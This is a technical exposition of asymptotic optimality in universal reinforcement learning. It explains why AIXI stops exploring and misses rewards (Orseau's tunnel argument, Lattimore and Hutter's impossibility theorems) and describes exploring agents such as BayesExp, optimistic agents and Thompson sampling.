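The corollary doesn't cover AIXI, even in an ergodic world, because AIXI's mixture also contains environments with traps. The deterministic version of the two-armed bandit shows the effect of these traps. Suppose we keep the weight of 0.05 for the environment in which B always gives reward 1, and add a trap with weight 0.10, in which the first pull of B leads to reward 0 forever on both arms. In the remaining environment, with weight 0.85, B always gives reward 0 but A still gives its usual reward.

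Even for an agent so patient that a single failed pull costs nothing, trying B is now worth only

0.05 × 1 + 0.85 × 1/2 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.475.

The agent now stays with A even as the horizon grows, because the threshold for w falls toward the weight of the trap instead of toward zero. If B is the good arm, the agent gets only half of the attainable reward, even though its environment is a simple bandit, the easiest kind of ergodic environment.

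The dogmatic prior makes AIXI expect that any departure from a chosen policy will lead to such a trap. Under this prior, AIXI might walk around a ring of ten rooms forever, collecting a reward of 1 in only one of them, when it could stay in that room and collect 1 at every step. Leike and Hutter identify the class of ergodic MDPs with an unbounded horizon as a notable exception. In that class, no reweighting of the prior can have this effect, as long as every weight stays positive.

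A designer could therefore get Hutter's guarantee by leaving all other environments out of the prior. But an agent with such a prior is certain that no mistake is final, and no evidence can change its mind. With the weights 1/k² and w = 0.05, it will try arm B at step 37. If B is the trap, the agent gets nothing from then on.

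## Asymptotic optimality: definitions and impossibility results

Hutter's theorem requires policies that succeed after any history, and no policy does this in all computable environments. Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve, because a policy only has to succeed on the histories it produces itself. Hutter conjectured that AIXI has a version of this property in all computable environments, but Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter examined whether any other policy could be asymptotically optimal in all of these environments. The answer depends on the version of the property, on whether the policy is computable, and on how far ahead the agent looks.

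### Versions of the property

Suppose policy π acts in environment μ and has produced the history h before step t. Let dₜ be its shortfall S(π, μ | h), the gap between the best possible value and the value of π. If the environment or the policy is random, h and dₜ are random too. A random quantity can approach zero in several senses, and each gives a different kind of asymptotic optimality. Each kind requires dₜ to approach zero in the corresponding sense in every environment of the class.

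| Asymptotic optimality | Condition as t grows |
|---|---|
| Strong | dₜ goes to 0 with probability 1 |
| Weak | the average (d₁ + … + dₜ)/t goes to 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | the expected value of dₜ goes to 0 |
| In probability | for every ε > 0, the probability that dₜ exceeds ε goes to 0 |

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions. The other two appear in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) and in Leike's thesis.

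All four versions concern a single policy that has to learn whatever its environment requires. For example, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite. An asymptotically optimal policy need not start with this skill, but it has to acquire it in that environment.

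An ε-version requires the shortfall to eventually stay within a tolerance ε with at least a given probability, both fixed in advance. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give a guarantee of this kind for random environments, for any ε above zero and any probability below 1. Their result covers finite and compact classes of environments, so it doesn't apply to the class of all computable ones.

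None of these conditions limits how long the agent may take. Leike compares optimality in probability to the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, which also allow a small error ε and a small chance of failure δ. Those guarantees usually limit the number of steps to a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, but Leike notes that no such limit is possible in general environments.

### Which version implies which

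Strong asymptotic optimality implies all the others. If the shortfalls go to zero, so does their average. Their expected values also go to zero, because a shortfall never exceeds 1.

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent. If the expected shortfall is 0.001, the shortfall exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 0.01. Conversely, if it exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 0.01, its expected value is at most 0.11, because the shortfall is never more than 1.

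Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other, as a two-armed bandit shows. The good arm always gives a reward of 1, the bad arm always gives 0, and the agent discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9. Each policy in the table pulls the good arm except at the times listed.

| When the policy pulls the bad arm | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | no | yes | no |
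| At step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but each such pull is followed by a second one | no | yes | yes |
| At all steps from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with probability 1/n for each n | no | no | yes |

The policy in the first row comes from Leike and colleagues. At step 1,024 it pulls the bad arm, and the next reward carries a tenth of the remaining weight, so its shortfall is at least 0.1. The same happens at every later power of two, so the shortfall doesn't go to zero, and since nothing here is random, neither does the expected shortfall. But each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of the shortfalls. After 1,024 steps the policy has made 11 bad pulls, and its average shortfall is about 0.01. After 1,048,576 steps it has made 21, and the average is about 0.00002.

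This policy loses only 11 units of reward in its first 1,024 steps, so denying that it is optimal in the limit may seem harsh. Lattimore and Hutter wanted a definition that tolerates such mistakes because they thought an agent could not learn the true environment without making some. They mention a stricter version of weak optimality, in which the number of serious errors in n steps grows more slowly than log n. The powers-of-two policy would fail it because its errors grow at the same rate as log n.

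The policy in the second row also pulls the bad arm infinitely often with probability 1, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. It is still strongly optimal, because the shortfall is an expectation taken before the agent randomly chooses an arm, and at step 1,000 it is only about 0.001. Cohen and colleagues point out that in a bandit like this one, strong optimality means that the probability of pulling the better arm goes to 1, while weak optimality means only that the share of pulls on that arm goes to 1.

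In the third row, once the policy makes the first bad pull, it is certain to make the second. Between the two pulls, its value is therefore at least 0.1 below optimal. This happens infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly optimal. Such moments become rare and improbable, however, so the policy still satisfies the other two versions of asymptotic optimality.

The last policy makes one random choice at each power of two and keeps it until the next. In the n-th block it chooses the bad arm with probability about 1/n, so its expected shortfall is also about 1/n, which goes to zero. But the sum of these probabilities is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent spends infinitely many blocks on the bad arm. Each block is as long as all the time before it, so by the end of a bad block the shortfall has been near 1 for about half of the agent's life or more. The average shortfall therefore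 does not converge to zero.

Both weaker versions thus allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Weak optimality limits the share of time the agent spends on them, and optimality in mean limits their probability.

### Choosing one's own history

Being self-optimizing is a much stronger requirement, because it also covers histories the policy would never produce. The reckless policy from the earlier example, which leaves at once for heaven or hell, is asymptotically optimal but not self-optimizing, because leaving can be a serious mistake after a history in which the agent has stayed.

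Averaging doesn't close this gap. Lattimore and Hutter consider a weak form of self-optimizing, in which the average shortfall must go to zero on every history. If any policy had this property in a class, AIXI would too, by an argument like Hutter's. But the weakly asymptotically optimal policy they constructed lacks it, and they explain that such a policy "must be allowed to choose its actions itself". It learns about the environment by experimenting, and a history produced by another policy may not contain the experiments it needs.

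### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

The three parts of Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 8 all concern the class of deterministic computable environments, where the history and the action determine the next percept. The theorem also assumes that policies are deterministic. AIXI's class of environments is larger, but a policy that fails in some deterministic environment also fails in any class that contains that environment.

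All three proofs construct an environment in which a given policy misses a large reward. The proof for the strong version uses the earlier pair of environments with the actions "up" and "down". In the familiar one, μ, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A run of "down" is long if it uses up more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began (at least 6 steps with geometric discounting at 0.95, and at least 29 at 0.99).

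Suppose that a deterministic policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal. Then in μ there is some step T after which π never starts a long run. At the start of each long run, π is about to earn nothing on more than a quarter of the remaining weight, so its value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. That is at least 1/8 below the optimum, and a strongly asymptotically optimal policy can fall that far short only finitely many times.

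Let ν be the altered environment for this T. It matches μ until the agent completes a long run of "down" actions that began at time T or later. The action that completes the run gives reward 1, and so does every "down" after it.

In ν, π receives the same percepts as in μ. Because it is deterministic, it also takes the same actions, so it never completes a long run and its value never exceeds 1/2. A policy that switches to "down" at any step after T loses at most a quarter of the weight before the high rewards begin, so its value is at least 3/4. So from step T on, π falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4, which contradicts the assumption that π is strongly optimal in every environment of the class.

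The proof doesn't require π to be computable, because a program for ν contains the number T and a rule for the discount weights but never has to run π. The weights do have to be computable, because the program uses them to recognise a long run. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some discount functions that no program can compute, but they expect these functions to be pathological.

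The ε-version, in which π only has to end up within ε of the best value, is also impossible for deterministic policies in this class when ε is below 1/8. The policy still has to stop making long runs in μ, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The argument does not rule out weak optimality. An agent with γ = 0.95 can start a six-step run of "down" at step 8, step 16, step 32 and so on. These tests take up about 100 of the first million steps, so the average shortfall in μ goes to zero. In ν the agent finds the hidden reward by about step 2T.

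The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to randomise. The proof uses determinism to infer that π takes the same actions in both environments, and to show that the value at the start of a long run is at most 3/8, since a deterministic agent about to make such a run is certain to complete it. Suppose the agent takes "down" with probability t^(−1/6) at each step t, independently of its earlier choices. With γ = 0.95, its shortfall in μ at step 1,000,000 is about 0.05, and it keeps falling. But the probability of six such actions in a row is about 1/t, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many long runs. If it switches permanently to "down" once that action has given a reward of 1, it is strongly optimal in μ and in every version of ν. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, call this the key advantage of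 randomised policies, and use it to build an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded.

### No computable policy is even weakly optimal

The second part of the theorem has the shortest proof. Let π be a computable deterministic policy, and let μ be an environment that gives reward 0 for the action π would take and reward 1 for any other. μ is computable because a program can run π on the history so far and check whether the agent's action matches. An agent that knows μ gets 1 at every step and π gets 0, so the shortfall is always 1, the largest possible, under any discounting.

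Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to earlier work by Legg and say that the result should not be surprising. However sophisticated a computable learner is, some environment contains a copy of it and uses the copy to predict its actions. Unlike in the first part, π must be computable here, because the environment has to run it at every step.

They left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to μ rules this out for policies whose action probabilities a program can compute from the history. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment estimates the probability of each to within 0.05. It gives a reward of 1 for the action with the lower estimate and 0 for the other. Whatever the history, the policy takes the rewarded action with a probability of at most 0.55, while an informed agent takes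 it every time, so the shortfall is always at least 0.45. Randomising can hide the agent's next action from the environment but not the action probabilities, so this part of the result depends on the policy being computable, whether or not it is deterministic.

This result could worry someone who wants to build a general agent. Any agent that runs on a real computer is computable, so the result applies to AIXItl and every other program that approximates AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. A computable policy might still be weakly optimal in some extremely large class of environments that excludes its own adversary. The reply is weaker if the environment contains other learning agents, which may well model the agent and act against it. Lattimore and Hutter concede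 that this could lead to an unlimited arms race in complexity.

### When the tests grow as fast as the agent ages

The third part of the theorem also concerns weak optimality, but allows the policy to be incomputable. It uses the discount weights γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), for which the weight remaining from step t on is 1/t. Half of that weight falls on steps t to 2t − 1, a period as long as the agent's life so far, and the other half falls on all later steps.

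In the environment μ, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives a reward of 1/4. A run of "down" is full if it begins at some step t and lasts t steps. For example, a full run that begins at step 1,000 lasts 1,000 steps.

Suppose that π is deterministic and weakly optimal, and that it starts a full run at step t. At each step in the first half of the run, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls on the rest of the run. The agent loses 1/4 on each of these remaining steps, so its shortfall throughout the first half is at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. When the run ends, its first half makes up a quarter of the agent's life, so the average shortfall over that life is at least 1/64. If π made infinitely many full runs, its average shortfall would be at least 1/64 infinitely often, and π would not be weakly optimal in μ. So there is again some step T after which π never starts a full run.

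The environment ν then matches μ, except that "down" pays 1 forever once the agent has completed a full run that began at T or later. Since π is deterministic and receives the same percepts as in μ, it never completes one, and its value is at most 1/2. A policy that takes "down" from any step t after T onward gets 1/4 on half of the weight and 1 on the other half:

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The shortfall of π is at least 1/8 at every step after T, so its average cannot go to zero.

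Testing less and less often fails here, because a single test takes up half of the agent's life. The table shows, for three kinds of discounting, the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight and, in brackets, the share of the agent's life that a test of this length would take up by the time it ended.

| Age at the start | 0.95^k | e^(−√k)/√k | 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 (12%) | about 14 (12%) | 100 (50%) |
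| 10,000 | 14 (0.14%) | about 139 (1.4%) | 10,000 (50%) |
| 1,000,000 | 14 (0.0014%) | about 1,390 (0.14%) | 1,000,000 (50%) |

Leike uses a similar family of environments to show that the agent must explore for an entire effective horizon, and do so infinitely often. If it always stops earlier, it may miss a reward that lies just beyond that point and still matters to it.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to hold for other discount functions whose horizon grows at least in proportion to age. Lattimore later proved this, and Leike gives the general statement that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than t for every ε.

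Leike also stresses that the result applies only to deterministic policies. A randomised agent can divide a full run into stages and decide at random after each stage whether to continue. If later runs have more stages and the agent is less and less likely to continue after each one, its shortfall in μ can go to zero even though it completes infinitely many full runs. Leike and colleagues prove optimality in mean for a randomised agent without any condition on the discount function, so it too is compatible with a fast-growing horizon.

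### Foresight helps in one class and hurts in the other

In ergodic Markov decision processes, the Bayesian agent succeeds because its horizon grows. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) satisfy Hutter's condition for those processes, since the ratio of successive weights approaches 1. In the large class, however, the same weights make even weak optimality impossible for deterministic policies.

| Effective horizon | Bayes-optimal policy, prior over ergodic processes only | Deterministic policies, all computable environments |
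|---|---|---|
| Bounded, as with 0.95^k | may stay suboptimal forever | some are weakly optimal |
| Grows like √t, as with e^(−√k)/√k | becomes optimal | some are weakly optimal |
| Grows like t, as with 1/(k(k + 1)) | becomes optimal | none is weakly optimal |

The difference lies in how long an agent must explore. In an ergodic process with finitely many states, reaching a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible fraction of the horizon as it grows. In a general environment, the length of the necessary test can depend on the agent's age. Rewards may be available only after a test that takes half the current horizon, so a longer horizon only makes the test longer.

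Lattimore and Hutter call this "surprising and unexpected". The middle row of the table shows that the conflict is avoidable. If the horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age, exploration can take up a vanishing share of both the horizon and the agent's life.

Lattimore and Hutter note that if discounting is replaced with a limit on total reward, as in Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, all three impossibility results still hold, but their proof that a weakly optimal policy exists no longer works.

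If AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is deterministic and therefore cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments under any computable discounting. It also cannot be weakly optimal if its horizon grows in proportion to its age. For slower-growing horizons, the theorem does not rule out incomputable policies that are weakly optimal, but Orseau had already shown that AIXI is not one of them.

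## Why AIXI is not asymptotically optimal

In his 2005 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. Lattimore and Hutter read this as the weak version of the property. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, whatever its prior, and that in some computable environments it then misses a better course of action forever. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper, which is often credited with this refutation, cites Orseau for it and proves a different result.

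### Grounds for the conjecture

In his 2003 overview, Hutter wrote that the convergence of AIXI's predictions "gives hope" that its actions could converge to the informed agent's. By analogy with sequence prediction, he expected no other agent to converge faster.

Hutter knew that accurate predictions alone did not establish that AIXI acts optimally, so he wanted theorems showing that if some policy has a desirable property in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. The self-optimizing theorem is one of these. He argued that failing at a task no policy can solve should not count against AIXI.

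A year before the refutation, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still cited the results on Pareto optimality and self-optimizing policies as important support for the claim that AIXI is universally optimal. It also listed what "universal optimality" should mean as an open problem, because a learner can converge to the informed agent in several senses.

### What Orseau proved

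At each step k, the original AIXI adds up the rewards it expects until some later step mₖ, without discounting them. Orseau's 2010 paper shows that this agent can be suboptimal, and extends the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, meaning one that is fixed in advance and changes only through Bayes' rule. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) considers agents whose horizon function is computable.

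*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, gives a version of the theorem for discounted rewards and credits it to Orseau and Leike. Suppose the class contains all computable environments, each environment in the class has a positive prior weight, and the discount weights are computable. Then, for some environment ν in the class and some step t₀, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in ν is 1/2 at every step from t₀ on.

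If the shortfall stays at 1/2, its long-run average is also 1/2, and its expected value does not go to zero. AIXI therefore fails all four versions of asymptotic optimality, not just the strong one, which no deterministic policy can meet.

### The last experiment

The proof of this version uses an environment μ in which experimenting loses the agent a lot of reward. The agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1/2 per step, or enter a tunnel. The tunnel gives no reward, whatever the agent does, and leads back to where it started. If the agent enters at step t, the tunnel is just long enough that at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left when it comes out.

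| Step of entry | Length of tunnel with weights 0.95^k | Length with weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | Value of entering, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 180 | about 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 270 | about 1 trillion | 0.000001 |

A program for μ has to work out these lengths, which is why the horizon must be computable.

Suppose AIXI entered the tunnel infinitely often in μ. Just before an entry at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. AIXI's estimate of its own value approaches the true value by on-policy value convergence, so the estimate would have to be close to zero at late entries.

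But AIXI's estimate can't get that low. Staying outside forever has value 1/2 in μ. Since μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its updated weight never falls below its prior weight, w(μ). Staying outside is therefore always worth at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, so its estimate is never below w(μ)/2, and it enters the tunnel only finitely often.

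If w(μ) is 1/1,000, for example, AIXI's estimate is never below 0.0005. The true value of entering at step 10,000 is at most 0.0001, so AIXI would enter then only if it still overestimated its prospects by at least 0.0004. It can make errors this large only finitely many times, but the proof doesn't establish when the last one occurs.

Let t₀ be a step after the last entry into the tunnel. The environment ν is identical to μ before t₀. From t₀ on, entering the tunnel gives reward 1 at that step and every later one, while staying outside still gives 1/2. A program for ν is a program for μ with the number t₀ added, so ν is computable even if no algorithm can find t₀.

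In ν, AIXI sees exactly what it would see in μ, so it takes the same actions and never enters after t₀. Its value is 1/2 and the best possible value is 1. (This assumes that AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule. If it breaks them at random, one can choose t₀ so late that it has stopped entering with a probability of 99%.)

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proofs also use a reward that the policy can reach only through an action it has stopped taking, but to show that it stops, they have to assume that the policy is optimal in the familiar environment. Orseau's theorem doesn't need this assumption, because AIXI's own calculation leads it to stop taking the action.

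### A small agent that stops

A simpler example shows how exploring becomes the worse choice under this calculation. It uses the prior and the discount factor, 0.9, from Cohen and colleagues' illustration of the same effect. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm B gives nothing before some step i and a reward of 1 from then on. With steps counted from 0, the prior weight of each i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), and the remaining weight of 1/2 goes to the case where B never gives a reward.

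At step 0, B already gives a reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once and otherwise pulling A has a value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for always pulling A, so the agent has to explore at some point. But if B gives nothing at step n, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/(n + 3). A success can raise the agent's value by at most 1/2, and if B never gives a reward, even one more test lowers the value by 0.05.

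| Step of the last failed test | Probability that B ever pays | Expected gain from more tests, at most | Expected loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The gain in the third row is an upper limit that no plan reaches, so the agent never tests again after a single failed test at step 8 or later. It makes at most nine failed tests ever. If B starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent will have stopped testing long before, and it gets half of the attainable reward from that step on.

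Tests in this example last only one step, so testing forever could be worthwhile for an agent whose horizon grows fast enough. The tunnel prevents this because its length grows with the horizon, so entering it always means giving up nearly all of the agent's remaining discounted reward.

### Why Bayes-optimality is no protection

AIXI gives ν a positive weight from the beginning. As long as AIXI stays out of the tunnel, ν and μ both predict the actual history perfectly, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the prior. The weight of ν can rise a little as other environments are ruled out, but never above w(ν)/(w(ν) + w(μ)).

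Suppose that specifying t₀ makes the program for ν 20 bits longer than the program for μ. AIXI then treats ν as about a million times less likely than μ. Entering the tunnel would gain AIXI 1/2 in ν and lose it almost 1/2 in μ. Weighted by likelihood, the gain counts for less than 0.0000005, so staying outside is correct by the standard of the mixture, even though it is wrong at every step in ν.

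Raising the weight of ν until AIXI enters the tunnel at t₀ would not make it asymptotically optimal, because the theorem applies to the new prior too. AIXI would make its last entry at some later step, and another environment would change after that. Infinitely many possible times for the change share a total weight of 1, so the weight of all changes still to come must shrink toward zero. Under a universal prior it shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. AIXI may therefore experiment for much longer than the agent with two arms, but not forever.

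Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a policy whose shortfall eventually stays within ε in every environment of a class also ends up within ε of the best value in the mixture. The converse is false, because AIXI has no shortfall in the mixture but, by Orseau's theorem, is not asymptotically optimal.

None of this conflicts with on-policy convergence. In ν, AIXI correctly expects its policy to earn 1/2 per step. It is wrong only about what would happen in the tunnel, which it never enters. The refutation relies on the same convergence that gave Hutter hope. An agent enters an unrewarding tunnel again and again only if it keeps expecting reward from it, and AIXI can be wrong about the results of its own behaviour by more than any given margin only finitely many times.

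Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. Lattimore and Hutter find it somewhat surprising, because Bayesian agents are normally assumed to balance exploration against exploitation in a principled way. They compare it to known cases where Bayesian inference from passively observed data fails to find the truth, though they note that the details are very different. In Orseau's case, the agent's forecasts are right for the actions it actually takes.

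*From AGI to ASI* presents the same behaviour as a strength. Unlike agents that get a bonus for novelty, AIXI explores only where it expects exploring to be useful, and it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about the environment. This describes AIXI's decisions fairly, but the word "certain" can mislead. AIXI has collected no evidence about the tunnel since its last visit, and it is confident that the tunnel is still worthless after t₀ because its prior favours a program without the number t₀ in it.

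### Every prior, or some prior

Orseau's theorem and the theorem about the dogmatic prior both show that AIXI can behave badly, but they fix different things first.

| | Orseau | Leike and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Given | any prior with positive weights | any computable deterministic policy π |
| There exists | an environment in which AIXI with that prior stays 1/2 below the best value | a universal prior that makes AIXI imitate π while π promises more than ε |
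| Would a better prior help? | only in that environment; AIXI then fails in another | yes, as far as this theorem goes |
| Where the failure can appear | in an environment that changes after AIXI has stopped exploring | even in a simple bandit, from the first step |

Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal even with a sensible prior, which the dogmatic prior alone does not establish. The theorem does not cover how AIXI performs in simple environments or early on, where a dogmatic prior can do the most harm.

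The order also matters within Orseau's theorem, because the environment depends on the prior through t₀. No single environment defeats AIXI under every prior. If a deterministic computable environment has a prior weight of 0.99, its weight can't fall while it is the true environment, so by Hutter's lemma on shortfalls, AIXI always stays within 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, of the best value there. Someone who knew which environment AIXI would face could therefore choose a prior that works in it, but AIXI is meant for the case in which nobody knows this.

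### How recent papers put it

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites Orseau's two papers alongside Leike and Hutter's, and summarizes them as showing that one can choose a "bad universal prior" under which AIXI will not converge to acting optimally. This is true and fairly summarizes Leike and Hutter, but it is much too weak as a summary of Orseau, because it wrongly suggests that a good universal prior would solve the problem.

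Kim and Lee write that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal even up to a tolerance ε below 1/4. They credit this result to Lattimore and Hutter and don't attribute AIXI's failure to its prior. The original proof directly establishes the result only for ε below 1/8, but the tunnel example proves it for any ε below 1/2. A deterministic policy that keeps entering the tunnel in μ falls short of the optimal value by almost 1/2 each time, and one that stops entering falls short by 1/2 forever in the matching ν.

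However, this explanation leaves out what is specific to AIXI. With geometric discounting, a deterministic agent could be weakly optimal in both μ and ν if it kept entering the tunnel, but less and less often. Determinism therefore doesn't explain why AIXI is not even weakly optimal.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) repeats the old claim. It calls an agent universal if, given enough time, it can match or surpass any other policy in all computable environments with a nonzero prior, and adds that "AIXI achieves this in theory", which Orseau's theorem contradicts. The paper then argues that Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, converges to AIXI's behaviour and so finds the optimal actions without getting trapped in worse ones for lack of data. But an agent that converges to AIXI's behaviour will also stop exploring when AIXI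 does.

Hutter's defence is that AIXI cannot be blamed for failing where every policy fails. This doesn't apply to weak asymptotic optimality under geometric discounting, because Lattimore and Hutter's policy achieves it in all deterministic computable environments but AIXI does not. The relative theorems Hutter hoped for therefore don't extend to this criterion.

In the 2013 paper, Orseau still maintained that AIXI's behaviour is the most rational, and took the result as a sign of how difficult universal reinforcement learning is. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau had already kept the Bayesian method but replaced the goal of gaining reward with that of exploring the world. An agent with only this goal gives up no reward by exploring, and Orseau proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal, by its own measure of success, for a class of horizon functions.

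## Agents that do become optimal in the limit

AIXI misses better courses of action because it stops exploring, so the obvious fix is to make an agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. The agent has to explore often enough, and for long enough at a time, to find every hidden reward, while still spending almost all of its time on what it already knows to be good. Several agents do this, but they use different rules for when to explore, and they reach different versions of asymptotic optimality.

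### Random bursts

Lattimore and Hutter built the first of these agents in the same 2011 paper that contains their impossibility theorems. It plans for the first environment that fits the whole history, on a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments, rather than averaging over environments. If the list runs from simple to complex, they expect the agent to act much like AIXI, except that it keeps exploring. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of log t steps in which it chooses every action by a coin flip (the paper assumes only two actions, for convenience).

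In the first million steps the agent starts about 14 bursts, which last about 95 steps in total if log is the natural logarithm. The fraction of steps spent in bursts goes to zero. With geometric discounting, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, with probability 1 over its coin flips.

The agent only moves down the list and never moves past the true environment μ, so it eventually settles on some environment ν that fits everything it will ever see. Suppose that the agent still lost a fixed amount of value on average by planning for ν. Then infinitely many bursts would start at steps where the best policy for μ is clearly better than the agent's plan. In each of these bursts, the coin flips have the same small chance of reproducing that better policy for a whole effective horizon, so with probability 1 this eventually happens. The percepts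 would then contradict ν, because ν already predicts correctly what the agent's usual plan brings, and if it were also right about the better policy, the agent would have chosen that policy.

Bursts are necessary because some rewards appear only after several unusual actions in a row. An agent that explored at each step t independently with probability 1/t would explore infinitely often, but on average it would explore at two consecutive steps only once.

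The guarantee may take an extremely long time to have any effect. With γ = 0.95, ruling out an average loss of 0.1 requires bursts of about 72 steps. The agent first makes bursts this long around step 10^31, and each has about a 1 in 10^22 chance of containing the right actions.

Weak optimality doesn't require real randomness. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness can replace the coin flips, which makes the agent deterministic. They left the case of random environments open, and predicted that AIXI itself would become weakly optimal if it explored in a similar way.

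### Exploring while there is something to learn

BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, adds exploration to AIXI. *AIXIjs* describes it as a combination of AIXI with an agent that seeks only information. At every step, BayesExp calculates how much it would expect to learn by following the most informative policy. If this amount exceeds a threshold εₜ, which falls toward zero over time, it follows that policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would.

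The amount learned is the relative entropy between the environments' new and old weights. If two environments are equally likely, an experiment that distinguishes them yields ln 2, or about 0.69. If one of them already has a weight of 0.99, the same experiment yields only about 0.056 on average.

This rule makes the agent enter Orseau's tunnel, which AIXI stops entering because it expects no reward there. Suppose only two environments are left. In one the tunnel is still worthless, and in the other, which is a million times less likely, the tunnel now gives a reward of 1 forever. Entering is still worth about 0.000015 in information, and this value doesn't shrink while the agent stays outside. The threshold eventually falls below this value, so BayesExp enters.

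The agent doesn't spend its whole life exploring, because the total information it expects to gain is at most the entropy of its prior. If the entropy is 5, the agent expects to go through at most 500 exploratory phases before the threshold falls below 0.01.

BayesExp is also weakly asymptotically optimal in random environments. Leike and colleagues add the condition that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Each exploration phase lasts a full horizon, so under power discounting a single phase could take up half of the agent's life.

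### Optimism

Sunehag and Hutter's agents are optimistic and have no exploratory phases. AIXI averages over the environments that fit the history, whereas an optimistic agent picks the one in which it could achieve the highest value. It follows the best policy for that environment until its percepts contradict the environment, and then picks again.

In the earlier example, action a always gives a reward of 0.5, while b gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. An impatient Bayesian agent that assigns A a weight of 0.8 never tries b. The optimistic agent ignores the weights and plans for B, where it can get a reward of 1. If the first reward is 0, it rules out B and takes a from then on, so it acts suboptimally for only one step.

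Optimism works because an error the agent never detects can't make it do worse than optimal. As long as its chosen environment fits the percepts, the agent receives the rewards that environment predicts, and no other environment consistent with the percepts allows a higher value. The true environment is one of the consistent ones, so the agent gets at least the best value achievable in it.

With finitely many deterministic environments and geometric discounting, the agent's optimistic predictions can fail only finitely often, and from some step on it is exactly optimal. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps on which the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum. Such bounds are rare in this literature. With values between 0 and 1, there are at most n ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) such steps, where n is the number of environments and γ is the discount factor. For 100 environments, γ = 0.95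 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,600 steps.

In random environments, the percepts may never completely rule out a wrong hypothesis. The agent therefore drops an environment once the probability that environment gave to the percepts falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any environment gave them. With n environments, the probability that this rule discards the true one is at most z(n − 1). If the true environment is kept, the agent's shortfall eventually stays below any given ε. With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, this guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. A similar result holds for compact classes, which may be infinite but can be approximated to any accuracy by finitely many environments.

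The optimistic method doesn't carry over to the class of all computable environments. However often the agent has received less reward than it expected, some computable environment fits its entire history and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. An optimistic agent would plan for one such environment after another without ever settling on one.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed in 1933 that someone choosing between uncertain options should pick each with the probability that it is the best. Leike and colleagues turned this idea into an agent for general environments. The agent draws an environment ρ with probability equal to ρ's current weight and follows the best policy for ρ for one effective horizon. Then it updates the weights and draws again. The share of the discount weight that lies beyond this horizon falls toward zero over time.

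In the example with actions a and b, the agent draws B with probability 0.2 and then takes b. If B is the true environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 and learns that it is in B. If it draws A, it takes a and learns nothing, so the weights stay the same and the next draw again has a 0.2 chance of picking B. After 20 draws, the probability that it still hasn't tried b is about 1%.

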